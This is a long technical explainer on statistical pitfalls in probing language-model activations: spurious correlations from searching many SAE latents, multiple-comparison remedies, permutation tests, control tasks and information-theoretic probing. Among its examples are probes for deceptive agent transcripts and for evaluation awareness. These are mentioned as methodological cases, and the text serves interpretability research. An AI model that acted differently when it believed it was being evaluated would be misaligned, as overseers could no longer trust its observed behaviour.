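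Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious*, worked out how high the best correlation gets by chance. They call this the maximum spurious correlation. For n examples and p independent features that have nothing to do with the label, the largest absolute correlation R follows

n R² ≈ 2 ln p − ln(ln p) + T

where T is a random term that does not depend on n or p. Its median is about −0.4, and it exceeds 4.8 in 5% of cases. The first term dominates when p is large, so R is roughly √(2 ln p / n).

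With 131,072 latents and 200 examples, the rough formula gives a largest chance correlation of 0.34. The fuller one gives a median of 0.32, with 5% of searches above 0.36. A single latent named in advance would have a chance correlation below 0.14 in 95% of cases. If its values were roughly normal, a latent with a chance correlation of 0.32 would sort the 200 examples with about 63% accuracy and could look useful, but its accuracy on new examples would fall to 50%.

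The number of latents searched has only a small effect on the chance correlation, which depends on the logarithm of that number. Searching eight times as many latents would raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.35, while using four times as many examples would halve it from 0.32 to 0.16. A team worried about spurious latents will usually gain more by labelling more data than by using a smaller SAE.

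These figures are at best a guide for real SAEs. The formula assumes independent features without heavy tails, and Fan and colleagues warn that the maximum is sensitive to them. SAE latents are zero on most inputs and sometimes large on the rest. A latent that is active on only three of the 200 examples cannot have a correlation above about 0.12 with a balanced label, which means many latents have little chance of producing the maximum. Others may overlap so much that they count as one. Running the same search on shuffled labels accounts for both the sparsity and the overlap.

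### Choosing the best combination

Chance correlations get much higher when the search can combine several features. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with gene-expression data from 90 people. They tried to predict the activity of one gene, CHRNA6, from 47,292 other expression measurements. They used the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. The lasso kept 25 measurements. An ordinary regression on those 25 gave fitted values that had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's measured activity.

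That would normally count as an excellent fit. But the best 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements would typically reach 0.995 on 90 people, so 0.92 is no better than chance. Fan and colleagues then raised the penalty to get smaller models:

| Measurements in the model | Correlation with the real values | Median of the best chance fits | Level that 10% of the best chance fits exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
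| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

Only the models with two and three measurements did better than 90% of chance fits. As the models grew, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.92, but the chance level rose faster.

The 25 measurements may still be related to the gene despite this result. The benchmark is the best fit that any 25 measurements could give, but the lasso is not designed to find the best 25, so a real but modest signal can fall short. Fan and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulations with 400 features, four of which really affected the outcome. With 100 examples, the fit failed the check in 40% to 70% of datasets, depending on how strongly the features were correlated. With 160 examples, it failed in 3% to 20%. A fit that fails the check is not evidence of a signal,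 but new data could still show that the signal is real.

Yes-or-no labels give similar results. In *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions*, Fan and Zhou (2015) used 10,707 genes to predict which of 246 patients in German trials for neuroblastoma, a cancer, would survive three years without a relapse or similar event. The lasso kept 40 genes, but its fit was not significantly better than the best chance fit with 40 genes. The largest model that did beat chance had 17 genes.

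### Accounting for the search

There are four common ways to deal with a search over layers or features:

| Remedy | What the team does | What it gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested selection | Chooses the layer on validation data, then scores it once on untouched test data | A test score that the search has not inflated | Leaves less data for each step |
| Bonferroni | Divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons | At most a 5% chance of any false positive | Too strict when the scores are correlated |
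| Benjamini–Hochberg | Ranks the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 5% × k/m, then accepts the first k | On average, at most 5% of the accepted findings are false | Does not vouch for any single finding |
| Maximum statistic | Repeats the whole search on null labels and records the best score each time | At most a 5% chance of any false positive, with correlations taken into account | Needs many repetitions |

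Nested selection is the simplest choice for a team that wants to report one number. The team could set aside 57 of its 283 training statements, use them to choose among the 33 layers, and score only the chosen layer on the 71 test statements. A null probe would then average 50% again. With so few validation statements, the team may pick a poor layer, which would lower the probe's accuracy but not bias the test. Both splits need to keep each group's statements together.

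The team can also do this with cross-validation, repeating the layer choice inside each training fold. The chosen layer may then differ between folds, so the final score measures the whole procedure rather than any particular layer.

Bonferroni and the maximum statistic allow the search to use the test data but require a higher score. With 100 balanced test items, a probe at a layer chosen in advance needs 59 correct answers to pass at the 5% level. Bonferroni for 33 layers raises this to 66, which is about right if the layers are independent. If all 33 gave identical answers, 59 would still be enough, because searching across them would not increase the chance of a false positive. The maximum statistic finds the right threshold between these extremes because each repetition on null labels preserves the correlations between layers.

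Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, use a permutation test for SAE latents. They compared a model's answers to introspective prompts with its answers to practical ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. In each of 200 repetitions, they randomly split the answers into two sets of the original sizes and recorded the largest difference in average activation over all latents. A real difference is therefore compared with the largest of tens of thousands of chance differences.

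Their version used raw differences, so latents with large activations determined the threshold, and a latent with small activations may fail to reach it even if it separates the answers well. They also shuffled answers individually, although up to 100 came from the same prompt. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so shuffling each prompt's answers together would probably produce larger chance differences.

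Benjamini–Hochberg limits the share of discoveries that are false. *Challenges of Big Data analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2014) describes how researchers who test thousands of genes have adopted this goal in place of preventing any false discovery. A team looking for latents to study further could do the same. If 1,000 latents pass with the false discovery rate set at 5%, about 50 of them may be false. That is acceptable for a list of candidates that the team will test again, but not if the team picks the most striking latent and presents it as the model's representation of truth. The standard guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way.

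All four remedies depend on an accurate count of everything the team tried. If the team looks at the test score, rewrites the prompt and runs the probe again, the test set has become part of the search, and a correction for only the 33 layers won't account for the extra attempt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data with the same question and got different results. A single team that tried several of those analyses and kept the best would also have run a search, even if it didn't realise it.

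## How is a permutation test run on a probe, and what does it rule out?

If a team fixes the layer in advance and keeps the test set untouched, the formula for coin tosses gives the range of scores to expect from a probe by chance. Cross-validation, tuning and a search over layers all change that range, and no simple formula covers them together. A permutation test instead estimates the range by shuffling the labels many times and putting each shuffled set through the same steps as the real labels.

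### The procedure

1. Fix the whole pipeline: how to split the data, which layers, token positions and penalties to try, how to choose among them, and which score to report. Run it on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels and leave the activations alone. If some examples belong together, such as the tokens of one document, the shuffle has to respect that.
3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, including tuning and the choice of layer, and record the score the pipeline reports.
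4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times with a fresh shuffle each time. The studies below use between 100 and 1,000 shuffles.
5. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

Steps that don't use the labels, such as running the text through the model, don't need to be repeated for each shuffle. Suppose the team searches 33 layers and the best one scores 75% on the Spanish statements. If the best layer reaches 75% in 3 of 200 shuffles, p is 4/201, or about 0.02.

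### Why the formula adds 1

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is equivalent to one more random shuffle, so the real score is equally likely to land at any of the B + 1 ranks among itself and the B null scores. When b null scores are at least as high as the real score, the real score has rank b + 1, and the chance of a rank that good or better is (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this and notes that the formula is the share of shuffles scoring at least as high as the real labelling, if the original order counts as one of the shuffles.

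Many researchers report b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this raises the false positive rate. With a 5% threshold, the actual rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, for 20 shuffles. For 200 shuffles it is 11/201, or 5.5%, which hardly matters for a single test.

The added 1 matters a great deal when researchers run thousands of tests. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles and no gene has any effect, about 30 genes will beat every shuffle by chance. Without the added 1, their p-values are exactly zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Omitting it when testing the 131,072 latents of a large SAE under the same conditions would produce about 130 such false discoveries.

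The formula also limits how small p can get. With B = 200, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005, however strong the probe is. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, tested probes that predict a state-of-mind score for short sentences from five sets of activations or embeddings. Their R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, but all five had a p-value of 0.00498. When p-values are all at the minimum, probes have to be ranked by their scores instead.

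The number of shuffles matters more near the threshold. If 5% of all possible shuffles beat the real score, a test with 200 shuffles will usually give a p-value between 0.02 and 0.08. With 1,000 shuffles, the range narrows to roughly 0.04 to 0.06.

### Which labels can trade places?

The argument about ranks holds only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the distribution of the data under the null hypothesis. Groups of related examples often violate this condition.

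Suppose a team has 40 transcripts of AI agents, 20 deceptive and 20 honest, and uses 50 tokens from each as separate examples, each with its transcript's label. The team tests the probe on 10 transcripts, or 500 tokens, and it gets 60% of the tokens right. If the team shuffles the 2,000 token labels individually, nearly all null scores will fall between about 46% and 54%, so 60% looks like overwhelming evidence. But if the probe gives every token in a transcript the same answer, 60% means it got only 6 of 10 transcripts right, and guessing would do at least that well about a third of the time.

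The team should instead shuffle the 40 transcript labels and give each transcript's new label to all its tokens. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shows how wide the null distribution can be when probes are fitted to models of brain recordings and the diagnoses are shuffled by participant. One probe separated Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.670, but the null scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099. A probe on another model scored slightly higher, at 0.687, but with a narrower null its p-value was 0.02.

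If the label varies within a document, such as when it marks whether a token is part of a person's name, the team can shuffle labels within each document so that each keeps the same number of positives. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) shuffled labels within each protein to test probes that predict which of a protein's building blocks line a pocket where a drug could bind. Shuffling across proteins would also have moved labels from proteins with large pockets to proteins with small ones, which they argue would make the null too easy to beat.

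Shuffling labels within documents may still make the null scores vary too little. Names often span several neighbouring tokens with similar activations, and a shuffle scatters their labels. Sliding the whole sequence of labels along the document by a random amount, and wrapping it around at the end, would keep each name's labels together.

Shuffling needs more care when one group can contain several labels. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained probes on 144 prompts from 18 scenarios to classify how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, using four labels that can be mixed within a scenario. For each shuffle, they randomly renamed the labels separately for each scenario, so that "favors" might become "challenges" throughout. Prompts that had shared a label within a scenario still shared one afterwards. The probes scored about 0.65 in balanced accuracy (the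 average of the accuracies on each class) on 98 separate prompts, with p = 0.001 from 1,000 shuffles.

*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to blocks nested inside other blocks, for brain-imaging studies with siblings and repeated measurements. Nested blocks can also control for a known confound in a probing result. Suppose most of the deceptive transcripts come from one benchmark and most of the honest ones from another. Shuffling transcripts only within each benchmark preserves the link between benchmark and label. The null probes can still learn to recognise the benchmark and will score above 50%, so the real probe has to score higher than they do.

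Restricted shuffles leave fewer arrangements available, and Winkler and colleagues warn that the test may lose power. With three deceptive and three honest transcripts, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p can never fall below 0.05. With five of each, there are 252. When there are so few arrangements, random shuffles will sometimes repeat the original one, and the usual formula is then slightly too cautious. If none of 100 random shuffles of two groups of five beats the real score, the formula gives p = 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth give the exact value as 0.0080.

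### Putting the search inside the loop

A team that reports its best layer should also take the best layer in every shuffle. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this for a probe that separates true from false statements, which come in pairs on the same topic. Each shuffle swaps the two labels in a random selection of pairs, reruns the scan of 29 layers, and records the highest held-out AUROC. None of 200 shuffles reached the real maximum, so p = 1/201. Because every shuffle repeats the scan, this p-value needs no further correction for choosing the best layer.

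The correction fails if part of the search happens before the shuffling. One of Zhao's five sets of activations came from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Zhao had picked in a preliminary sweep that used the labels. The shuffles started from layer 24, so they did not repeat that sweep. The choice of layer can hardly explain the resulting R² of 0.78, but it could account for much of a weaker score.

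The maximum also gives a threshold for every other candidate in the search. In the SAE study by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the largest difference between introspective and practical answers was 31.55, while the largest chance difference averaged 1.43 across shuffles and stayed below 3.34 in all but the most extreme ones. The latent that ranked first in their main analysis had a smaller difference, 11.87, but it also passes because this is still far above the largest chance differences across all the latents.

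Each shuffle has to be the same at every layer. Otherwise the null scores at neighbouring layers become independent, even though the real scores are closely related. This matters even more for claims about where in a network some information first appears. A common rule is to report the first layer at which a probe beats its null for three layers in a row. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested this rule on synthetic data with correlated layers and a weak signal added from layer 20 onward. The rule put the onset at layer 1, because correlated noise easily produces three high scores in a row.

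They then measured how often such rules detected an onset in a real 48-block protein model when the labels were shuffled. The three-layer rule did so in 12% to 17% of shuffles and a five-layer rule in 4% to 7%, against a target of 5%. With the real labels, the probes exceeded their thresholds at all 48 blocks, so there was no onset.

### A shortcut for ridge probes

Refitting everything can be slow. Ten-fold cross-validation at 33 layers with 1,000 shuffles requires fitting 330,000 probes, not counting any tuning.

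Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, avoids this by using ridge regression on labels of +1 and −1. The predictions of a ridge probe are a fixed linear function of the labels it was trained on. For an example i, let X be the table of activations outside i's fold. The probe's prediction for i is

ûᵢ = hᵢᵀ (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀ y

where y holds the labels of the training examples and α is the penalty. Everything in front of y depends only on the activations. The team can compute it once for each example and stack the results into a matrix Π, with zeros wherever two examples share a fold. For the Spanish data, Π has 354 rows and 354 columns at each layer. All the out-of-fold predictions are then

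û = Πy

The team can refit the probe on shuffled labels just by multiplying Π by the new y, which gives the same result as training all ten probes again. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 examples and 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

The shortcut works only if the folds and penalties do not depend on the labels. A team that tunes the penalty can still use it by computing one matrix per candidate value, plus matrices for the inner folds, and choosing the penalty again within each shuffle. The shortcut does not work for logistic regression because its predictions are not linear in the labels.

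### A test with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) runs a permutation test on a probe that could fit any labels, because it had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. The study gave language models 100 requests that conflict mildly with their trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question and responded in other ways to the remaining 58. The probe is trained to predict whether the model will ask a clarifying question from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

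Jalal-Kamali scored the probe by five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty by a second cross-validation within each training set. The permutation test repeated this entire procedure for 200 shuffles of the labels at every fourth layer.

The balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 onward it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, peaking at 0.866. It was above its null at every layer from 4 onward. From layer 16 onward it was higher than the scores from all 200 shuffles, so p was about 0.005 at each of those layers.

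Layer 0 did not pass, although its accuracy of 0.63 would have a p-value of about 0.005 if the 100 predictions were independent coin tosses. The permutation null must therefore have been wider than the coin-toss distribution. The coin-toss formula is unreliable in cross-validation because each example helps train the probes that score the others, so errors on different examples are not independent.

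The study tested each layer separately and did not compare the peak score with the best layer's score in each shuffle. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so a Bonferroni correction for 20 layers gives just under 0.10 at best. Getting below 0.05 would take 400 shuffles. Using the maximum over layers in each shuffle would have needed only the same 200. The result would almost certainly hold under that test, because the best layer in a shuffle would have to score about 37 points above chance to match the peak.

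### Asking for a margin as well

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. For each setup, they ran 100 probes on different random samples, usually of 1,600 sentences, and compared them with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a setup as a success only if its average accuracy was significantly higher than that of the shuffled-label probes and at least five points higher. They required the five-point difference because a small p-value does not mean that an effect is large.

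Li and Kim based the margin on probes at positions before a sentence's error appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears only at "likes", so at "dogs" the sentence is still as grammatical as its correct version. Probes at such positions differed from the null by between −2.62 and +1.65 points, and Li and Kim set the margin well above that range, at five points. By this standard, they conclude that a wide range of models encode grammaticality.

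The margin probably matters more than the significance test. Li and Kim used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, and with enough runs even a trivial difference between averages becomes significant. Suppose the real probes average 52%, the null probes average 50%, and both vary by 3 points from run to run. With 100 runs of each, the t-test gives a p-value of a few in a million, yet about a quarter of the null probes would score 52% or more. The runs also reuse the same sentences, so they are not independent. In a permutation test, more shuffles make the p-value more precise but do not push it towards zero.

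### Random directions and fixed probes

Some studies use comparisons that take less computation but leave out part of the procedure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* computes its probe's direction by averaging the difference in activations within 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an evaluator. The control uses random directions, so it doesn't repeat this fitting. It also doesn't repeat the choice of the best layer, which the claim depends on.

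The researchers could easily build a suitable null distribution by repeatedly swapping the two prompts in a random selection of the 16 pairs, recomputing the direction at every layer and recording the best AUROC. There are 65,536 possible arrangements. The resulting directions would come from the same prompts and averaging as the real one, so they would probably separate the test prompts by chance more often than a direction drawn at random from the whole space.

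Random directions are more useful in experiments that change the activations, because they directly test whether any interference would disrupt the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali removed the clarifying-question direction from the model while it answered. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 on one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying questions, respectively.

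A direction fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter control. Zhao used this control on embeddings from the BGE model. Removing the direction fitted to the real scores lowered the probe's R² from 0.791 to 0.499, while removing one fitted to shuffled scores lowered it only to 0.789.

Another substitute is a bootstrap over items, which keeps the fitted probe and resamples the scored examples many times to see how much the accuracy varies. This is reasonable for one probe on an untouched test set, but it leaves out the variation that comes from fitting, because a different training sample would have produced a different probe. Braun measured the false positive rates of both approaches in simulations for a method of detecting benchmark contamination. At a nominal rate of 5%, the bootstrap had a false positive rate of 3.0% to 8.7%, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for a permutation test that refits the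 probe.

### What a low p-value means

The null hypothesis of a label permutation test is that the labels are independent of the activations. A low p-value is evidence only against that hypothesis. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe this as testing whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data, and they also present a second test.

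The second test leaves the labels unchanged and shuffles each feature separately among the examples of the same class. Every feature keeps its relation to the label, but within each class the features lose their relations to one another. If the real classifier does no better than classifiers trained on such data, it gains nothing from those relations. A probe can pass the first test and fail the second. For activations, the result of the second test also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the activations changes the individual features.

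Neither test shows where an association comes from. A classifier given only fragments of the wording scored 99% on statements of the form "x is larger than y", and it would pass a label permutation test with the smallest possible p-value. A probe on the same statements would also pass, whether or not the model had compared the numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a mismatch between measurement and claim to report that a network computes a concept after finding that a probe can decode it.

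The most likely outside source of the clarifying-question probe's accuracy is the requests themselves, since some are more ambiguous than others. To estimate how much this explains, Jalal-Kamali fitted the same kind of probe to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had not written any of the replies. This probe predicted the larger model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The probe on the larger, 70-billion-parameter model scored about 14 points higher, but Jalal-Kamali notes that some of that difference may only reflect a more detailed representation of the same prompt.

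## What do control tasks and selectivity measure?

A permutation test can show that labels are related to activations, but not how a probe exploits the relation. When each label belongs to a single word, a probe can easily do this by memorising. "Walked" is nearly always a verb, so a probe that can tell which word an activation came from can learn a tag for every word in its training data. Most of those words also appear in the held-out sentences, so the probe will score well there whether or not the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks in 2019 to measure how well a probe can do by such memorising.

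### Building a control task

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which every word in a text gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task uses the same text, activations and tags:

1. List every word type in the corpus. A word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random tag for each type. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often, so that the mix of labels stayed close to the real one.
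3. Label every occurrence of a word with its type's tag, whatever the context.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to these labels and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this score from the score on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The sentence "she saw the saw" shows how this differs from shuffling the labels one by one:

| Word | Real tag | Shuffled labels | Control task |
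|---|---|---|---|
| she | pronoun | noun | verb |
| saw | verb | determiner | adjective |
| the | determiner | verb | noun |
| saw | noun | pronoun | adjective |

With shuffled labels, held-out accuracy falls to chance. In the control task, "saw" is labelled an adjective in the test sentences too, so a probe that has memorised this label gets it right. A control task depends on this overlap of words between training and test data, which would count as leakage in many experiments.

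The overlap also limits accuracy on the control task. A probe cannot learn the random tag of a word that is missing from the training data, so at best it tags every familiar word correctly and gives new words the most common tag. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, the maximum accuracy is about 97.4%.

Selectivity compares how well a probe learns the real task and the control task from the same activations. It has no p-value or false positive rate. The control labels are related to the activations through the identity of the word, so a control score is not a null in the sense of the permutation test.

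### The results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions with two recurrent layers. The table gives probe accuracies on the first layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
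| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags. On the control task the MLP is 21.6 points ahead, so much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags could come from memorising words. The linear probe also memorises a lot, getting 71.2% of the random tags right, even though researchers often choose linear probes for their simplicity.

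Limiting the rank of a linear probe to 10 forces it to compress each activation to ten numbers before choosing a tag. This lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the random ones. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to ten units works the same way. Using less training data also makes part-of-speech probes more selective, probably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a regular pattern than a long list of arbitrary tags. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time. It made the linear probe a little more selective and the MLP slightly less selective.

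Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find the word that each word attaches to grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real edges and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised its selectivity to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy on the real edges to 90.5%. Reducing the training data was a poor remedy because it lowered accuracy on the real edges too much.

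Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe tagged words with 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain its slightly higher accuracy. The reversal is less clear for dependency edges, where the MLP was also more selective on the second layer but the simplest probe was slightly more selective on the first (6.7 versus 6.2).

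### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but think control tasks are poor ones. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either. That removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best possible solution needs no learned weights, because it just copies each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at looking things up. Pimentel and colleagues question why that is desirable, since people also learn words by memorising them.

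The objection describes the task correctly, but the task is trivial partly by design. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how well a probe could do by lookup alone, so they used a task that can only be solved that way. It is a mistake to treat the control score as the part of the real score that came from memorising. A probe that can memorise arbitrary tags may still have used something else to predict the real ones.

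The two groups also disagree about some of the MLP's errors. The MLP often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", which the corpus labels as singular proper nouns, as plural ones, and the linear probe did this less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two clues, "proper noun" and "ends in -s", into a category the model may not represent. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so judging the model by the linear probe would mislead more often.

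### A control score depends on the model too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2. They used two ordinary probes and a method with no separate classifier. In that method, they placed 200 trainable vectors in front of the input, froze GPT-2's weights, and had it predict the tag as its next token. They repeated the experiments on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

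| Method | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.8 | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP | 24.4 | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 19.8 | 74.5% | 7.7% |

If control accuracy measured only the probe, it would be about the same in both copies of the network. It was lower in the random copy for every method, and for prompting it fell almost to the 6.6% that comes from always giving the most common control tag. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods, but it also learned almost nothing about the real tags on the random network. It scored 13.1% there, compared with 12.6% for always giving the most common tag and 47.9% for the MLP. By that test, prompting is the method least able to learn the task on its own.

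Hewitt and Liang's results support the same conclusion. Their linear probe scored 71% on the control task for ELMo's first layer, about 65% for the second, and 76% for a version with untrained recurrent layers. Control accuracy therefore rose in the untrained network, whereas it fell in Li and colleagues' random GPT-2. One likely reason is that the untrained version of ELMo kept its trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters.

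A control score is therefore best read as a property of the probe and the activations together. It can still be used to compare probes on the same activations. Comparing selectivity between models or layers is harder, because a difference can come from the task score or the control score.

### The data processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues also question the preference for simple probes. They start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

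I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the average loss of any probe on new data, in bits per label, is an upper limit on it. So H(T) minus the probe's loss is a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

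The same framework has the awkward consequence that a sentence S and the activations R that a model computes from it carry the same amount of information about the label T, if different sentences always produce different activations. Processing cannot add information about the label, so the data processing inequality gives I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). Because the activations are distinct, someone with unlimited resources could recover the sentence from them, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S) as well.

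If a network gives every sentence different activations, the activations for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. This is true whether the network is a good model, a bad one, or random, so a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about the model.

Hewitt and Liang accept the premise, having already written that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. The two groups disagree about what a probe is for. If the aim is to estimate the total information in the activations, the strongest probe is best, but we know the answer in advance. If the aim is to learn what information the model makes easy to extract, researchers have to limit the probe and justify the limit they choose. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease of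 extraction but do not offer one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed.

### Information that a limited probe can use

One way to define ease is to restrict the probe in the definition of information. Pimentel and colleagues mention work by Xu and colleagues (2020) as a possible exception to the lack of attempts to define ease. For a given family of probes, such as all linear ones, the usable information is the lowest average loss any probe in the family can reach without seeing the activations, minus the lowest any can reach with them.

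Suppose two independent numbers are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a label records whether they are equal. Together the numbers determine the label, so they contain one bit of information about it. A linear probe cannot predict the label better than chance, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer adds the product of the two numbers, a linear probe can read the label from it, and the usable information rises to one bit even though the total information has not changed. A probe with a hidden layer could already use the full bit before the product was added.

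Usable information, unlike total information, can grow from one layer to the next. The amount depends on the chosen family of probes, so we can't say how much a model represents without specifying that family. Restricting the family also does not eliminate memorising. The linear probe on ELMo got 71.2% of the random tags right, so the identity of a word is largely available to linear probes.

### Control functions and information gain

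To measure what context adds, Pimentel and colleagues leave the labels alone and degrade the activations instead. A control function c replaces each activation with something that contains less information. In their experiments it swaps the activation of a word in its sentence for a fixed vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the difference in remaining uncertainty:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

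They estimated each term by training 50 probes of varying size and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. They tested multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018. For English part-of-speech tags, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. BERT's activations leave 0.23 bits, and fastText word vectors, which ignore context, leave 0.39. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. Its gain over vectors that only identify the word is 0.41 bits.

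BERT beat fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it beat fastText in every language, with the largest gain, 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed for part-of-speech tagging is in the words themselves, so the task may be a poor test of how a model uses context.

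In theory the gain can't be negative, because the word is recoverable from its activation, but the gain for Turkish was −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which makes the tags harder to learn from BERT's activations than from simple word vectors. Even their strongest probes were therefore measuring how easily the tags could be extracted, along with how much information the activations held about them.

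A control function replaces activations with word vectors to measure how much knowing the word helps on the real labels. This is closer to Hewitt and Liang's concern than what a control task measures, which is how easily a probe could memorise words.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two approaches nevertheless amount to nearly the same thing. They begin by defending Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. They split a probe's average loss into

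loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones given the activations. A low loss, they say, can come from high information or from a small KL. But KL is never negative, so a small KL cannot bring the loss below H(T) − I(T; R). A low loss on new data always requires informative activations, even if all they contribute is the identity of the word.

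They then measure selectivity in loss instead of accuracy and show that its error as an estimate of information has almost the same form as the error in the gain. Their final step assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This holds for labels shuffled one by one but not for a random tag per word type, because a probe that can identify the word can learn its tag.

The experiments give weaker support than the mathematics. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by the gain in three languages. The rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz call the criteria highly correlated because these figures are similar to those they got by switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion. It seems fairer to say that none of the rankings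 agree much. The probe with the highest selectivity therefore can't be assumed to have the highest gain.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

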